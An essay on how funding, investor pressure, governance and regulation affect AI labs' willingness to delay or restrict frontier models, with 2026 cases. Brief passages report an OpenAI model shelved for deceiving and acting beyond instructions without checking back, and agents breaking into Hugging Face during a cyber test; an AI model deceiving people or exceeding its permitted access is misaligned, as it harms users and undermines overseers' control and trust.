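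Safety work is also expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. On that estimate, a lab that spends $1 billion on compute for such work needs about another $200 million to monitor it. Revenue from other customers also makes it easier for a lab to refuse one, as Anthropic refused the Defense Department, whose contracts were a tiny part of its sales.

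In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a lab racing to the frontier makes its competitors race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a lab can influence others from second place. That weakens the case for leading, though a lab far behind would have little to teach others.

The two arguments are compatible, because having money in the bank gives a lab freedom, but needing to raise more takes some of it away. OpenAI relies on investors for about half of its spending, so one would expect it to find a delay harder than Anthropic does, though both held something back in the autumn of 2026.

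### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed the release of its upcoming model, Astra, that summer. In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if the company never plans to release it.

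OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even so, it was selling GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of the August announcement.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was a major improvement at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

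OpenAI was burning cash faster than any other lab and had a funding round to complete, but it still canceled an improved product after its own tests. Investors still gave it more money in November. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry about financial dependence, which is that a lab in need of money will release a product whatever its tests show.

But canceling the release may have cost OpenAI little money. It had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, that same month, so it had new products to sell. It was also short of compute. Earlier in September, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A lab that can't serve more customers loses less by postponing a model that would attract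 them. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the wait was short. Its annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as at the end of September. The canceled release might be part of the reason, but outsiders can't separate its effect from other causes.

OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons for caution. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them. The announcement followed public warnings from former researchers and came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, a timing Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. So the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a flawed model were its only new product in a bad quarter. Outsiders also don't know how many models it has released despite similar doubts.

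### What Anthropic told investors, and what it did next

Anthropic's S-1 looks like better evidence for the worry. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other labs do not, but that other measures to slow development must apply to the whole industry. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right that it plays these down, the S-1 is a better guide to what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear than to what it would do.

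About a month later, and less than two weeks after its listing, Anthropic announced several costly steps that did not depend on what its competitors did. It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, according to Parekh.

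Anthropic also adopted its own version of Amodei's waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the gap as a sign of investor pressure. That is plausible, but fear of competitors would produce the same gap, because a lab acting alone will choose a shorter wait than it would accept if everyone had to follow the same rule.

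Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably set Anthropic back less than that suggests, because its other research continued and a lab short of compute can easily use chips for other work when they aren't needed for pre-training. Investors also seemed untroubled, although the evidence is weak: the shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement.

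These steps are consistent with the argument that money gives labs more freedom, because Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion when it took them. It might not have taken them without that money. The company also calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it can drop them if they become too expensive.

### Shorter tests and looser policies

Other cases support the critics more directly. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had limited safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process faster.

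Both explanations could be true. Automation can save a lot of time on a standard test, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Labs' safety policies also take competition into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any such decision. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead.

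Anthropic's change is the clearest of these cases, because one of the company's leaders named competition as a reason. That statement doesn't prove the motive was financial, since a lab with unlimited funds might also fear falling behind. None of these reports shows that a shortened test led to serious harm.

### How OpenAI's need for capital changed its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars on compute and staff, far more than it expected donors to give, so in 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take money from investors. It capped their profits. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

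By December 2024 OpenAI was saying that the cap made it harder to raise money. It wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide money on the scale it wanted. Some investors had put this requirement in their contracts. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading a $40 billion round in 2025, could have cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

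OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors.

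OpenAI's need for capital ended its cap on profits but not the nonprofit's control, though OpenAI might have given up both if public officials had not objected. This is the strongest evidence linking a change in a lab's control to money, because OpenAI cited its need for capital and an investor had made funding conditional on the change.

### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and can stop a release. When directors decide on safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

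Those formal powers are strong, but the Foundation is not much of an outside check because nearly the same people sit on its board and the company's. The committee also depends on the company's staff to report the test results.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of voting stock, which they lose if they join a competitor, and Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo. The founders lose their control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their share, *Fortune* reported in October. The Trust would then have much more power.

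Anthropic's public shareholders therefore can't vote to speed up or stop a release. Safety decisions rest mainly with the founders, who have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. This pledge lowers their personal stake in the share price, but employees who are paid partly in shares still have reason to care about it.

Founders also control the parent companies of two other labs. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet.

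The US government can slow a lab down too, sometimes without a formal order. According to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, it asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

### Power without votes

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no vote on the board, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom had been about to sell shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

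Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, chips and a license to the technology they had built, so the board risked keeping control of a company with few employees left. The employees' threat to leave probably mattered more than Microsoft's threat, but it was believable because they could go to Microsoft.

Anthropic's suppliers have subtler kinds of power. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, although it had already paid most of that by the time of the listing. A long delay to a new model could make Anthropic miss a target, which gives it a small extra reason to hurry, but the targets hardly matter while it has more than $100 billion on hand. From early 2027, SpaceX can take back its data centers on 90 days' notice. This is a more practical threat, because Anthropic couldn't quickly buy replacement capacity.

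A supplier can also push a lab toward caution, as Amazon did with the warning that reportedly led to the government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Lenders seem to have less influence, since no published term lets them decide when Anthropic releases a model. All these powers grow when a lab is short of money, because it then needs its suppliers and lenders to be patient. In late 2026, Anthropic could refuse most requests from any one of them, and OpenAI could probably refuse fewer.

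### The attempt to slow down together

Labs that fear losing ground by waiting alone have an obvious solution, which is for all of them to wait. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on limits. Third, governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call within hours, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang,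 whose company sold AI chips, did not.

OpenAI later made its own proposal, which would require labs to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't yet define the levels.

#### The antitrust problem

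American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement to delay new models, even for safety, would leave customers with older ones, perhaps at higher prices. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. They will have to show that an agreement existed, which is difficult if each executive only said in public what he thought. Labs are free to slow down independently, but meeting privately to settle the details would be much riskier. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of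 the antitrust experts consulted in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers' suspicion has some financial logic. If all the leading labs slowed down together, each could spend less on new models without losing customers to the others. A slowdown could therefore make AI safer and the labs richer, and outsiders would struggle to tell which aim mattered more to the labs.

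#### The charge of regulatory capture

A law would avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same rule haven't made a private deal. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

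Audits and evaluators cost a rich lab a smaller share of its income than a poor one, so rules that require them can protect the leaders. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chips for China, which would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors. But the rules he proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would bind Anthropic first. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, two positions that a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to take.

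In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day one by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates are well below the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain.

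In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the same group's modeling to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Lifland wants a far longer slowdown, and such forecasts are very uncertain. Still, the measures labs accept most easily seem to delay dangerous capabilities only briefly.

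### Chips as a point of control for regulators

Few companies make AI chips and their memory, so a government that wants to slow AI needs to deal with only a few suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to regulate than data or ideas because large data centers are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. The United States already uses export controls to restrict chip sales abroad.

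A government can also limit how labs use the chips they have. On December 8, 2026, a California senator introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier research from April 2027. It would also make them wait before using new models for that research. The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

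The spending threshold, more than the compute threshold, limits which companies qualify. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 35% utilization, 10^25 calculations take about 8 million chip-hours, which cost $16 million at $2 an hour. Many companies can afford that, but few spend $1 billion a year on research.

A cap of this kind would cost a lab less revenue than a ban on releases, because the lab could use the chips to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving customers, mostly research. If all of that counted as research, a cap of 50% would have moved about $2 billion of compute to serving customers, nearly doubling the amount used for that purpose. A lab that was rationing its product might even sell more in the short run. The cap would hurt the lab later, when its next model was worse than it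 could have been.

Enforcement would be harder than counting chips, because the same accelerator can run an experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Inspectors would need to see what each chip was doing, and a lab could describe an internal agent's work as a product test. Better methods also weaken any limit on compute, since a discovery that doubles the useful work from each chip offsets a halving of the compute.

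Controls on chip sales don't affect chips that labs already own, and buyers can get around them by renting chips abroad or smuggling them, as some Chinese companies have done. The United States also needs cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments may not want their chip companies to lose sales.
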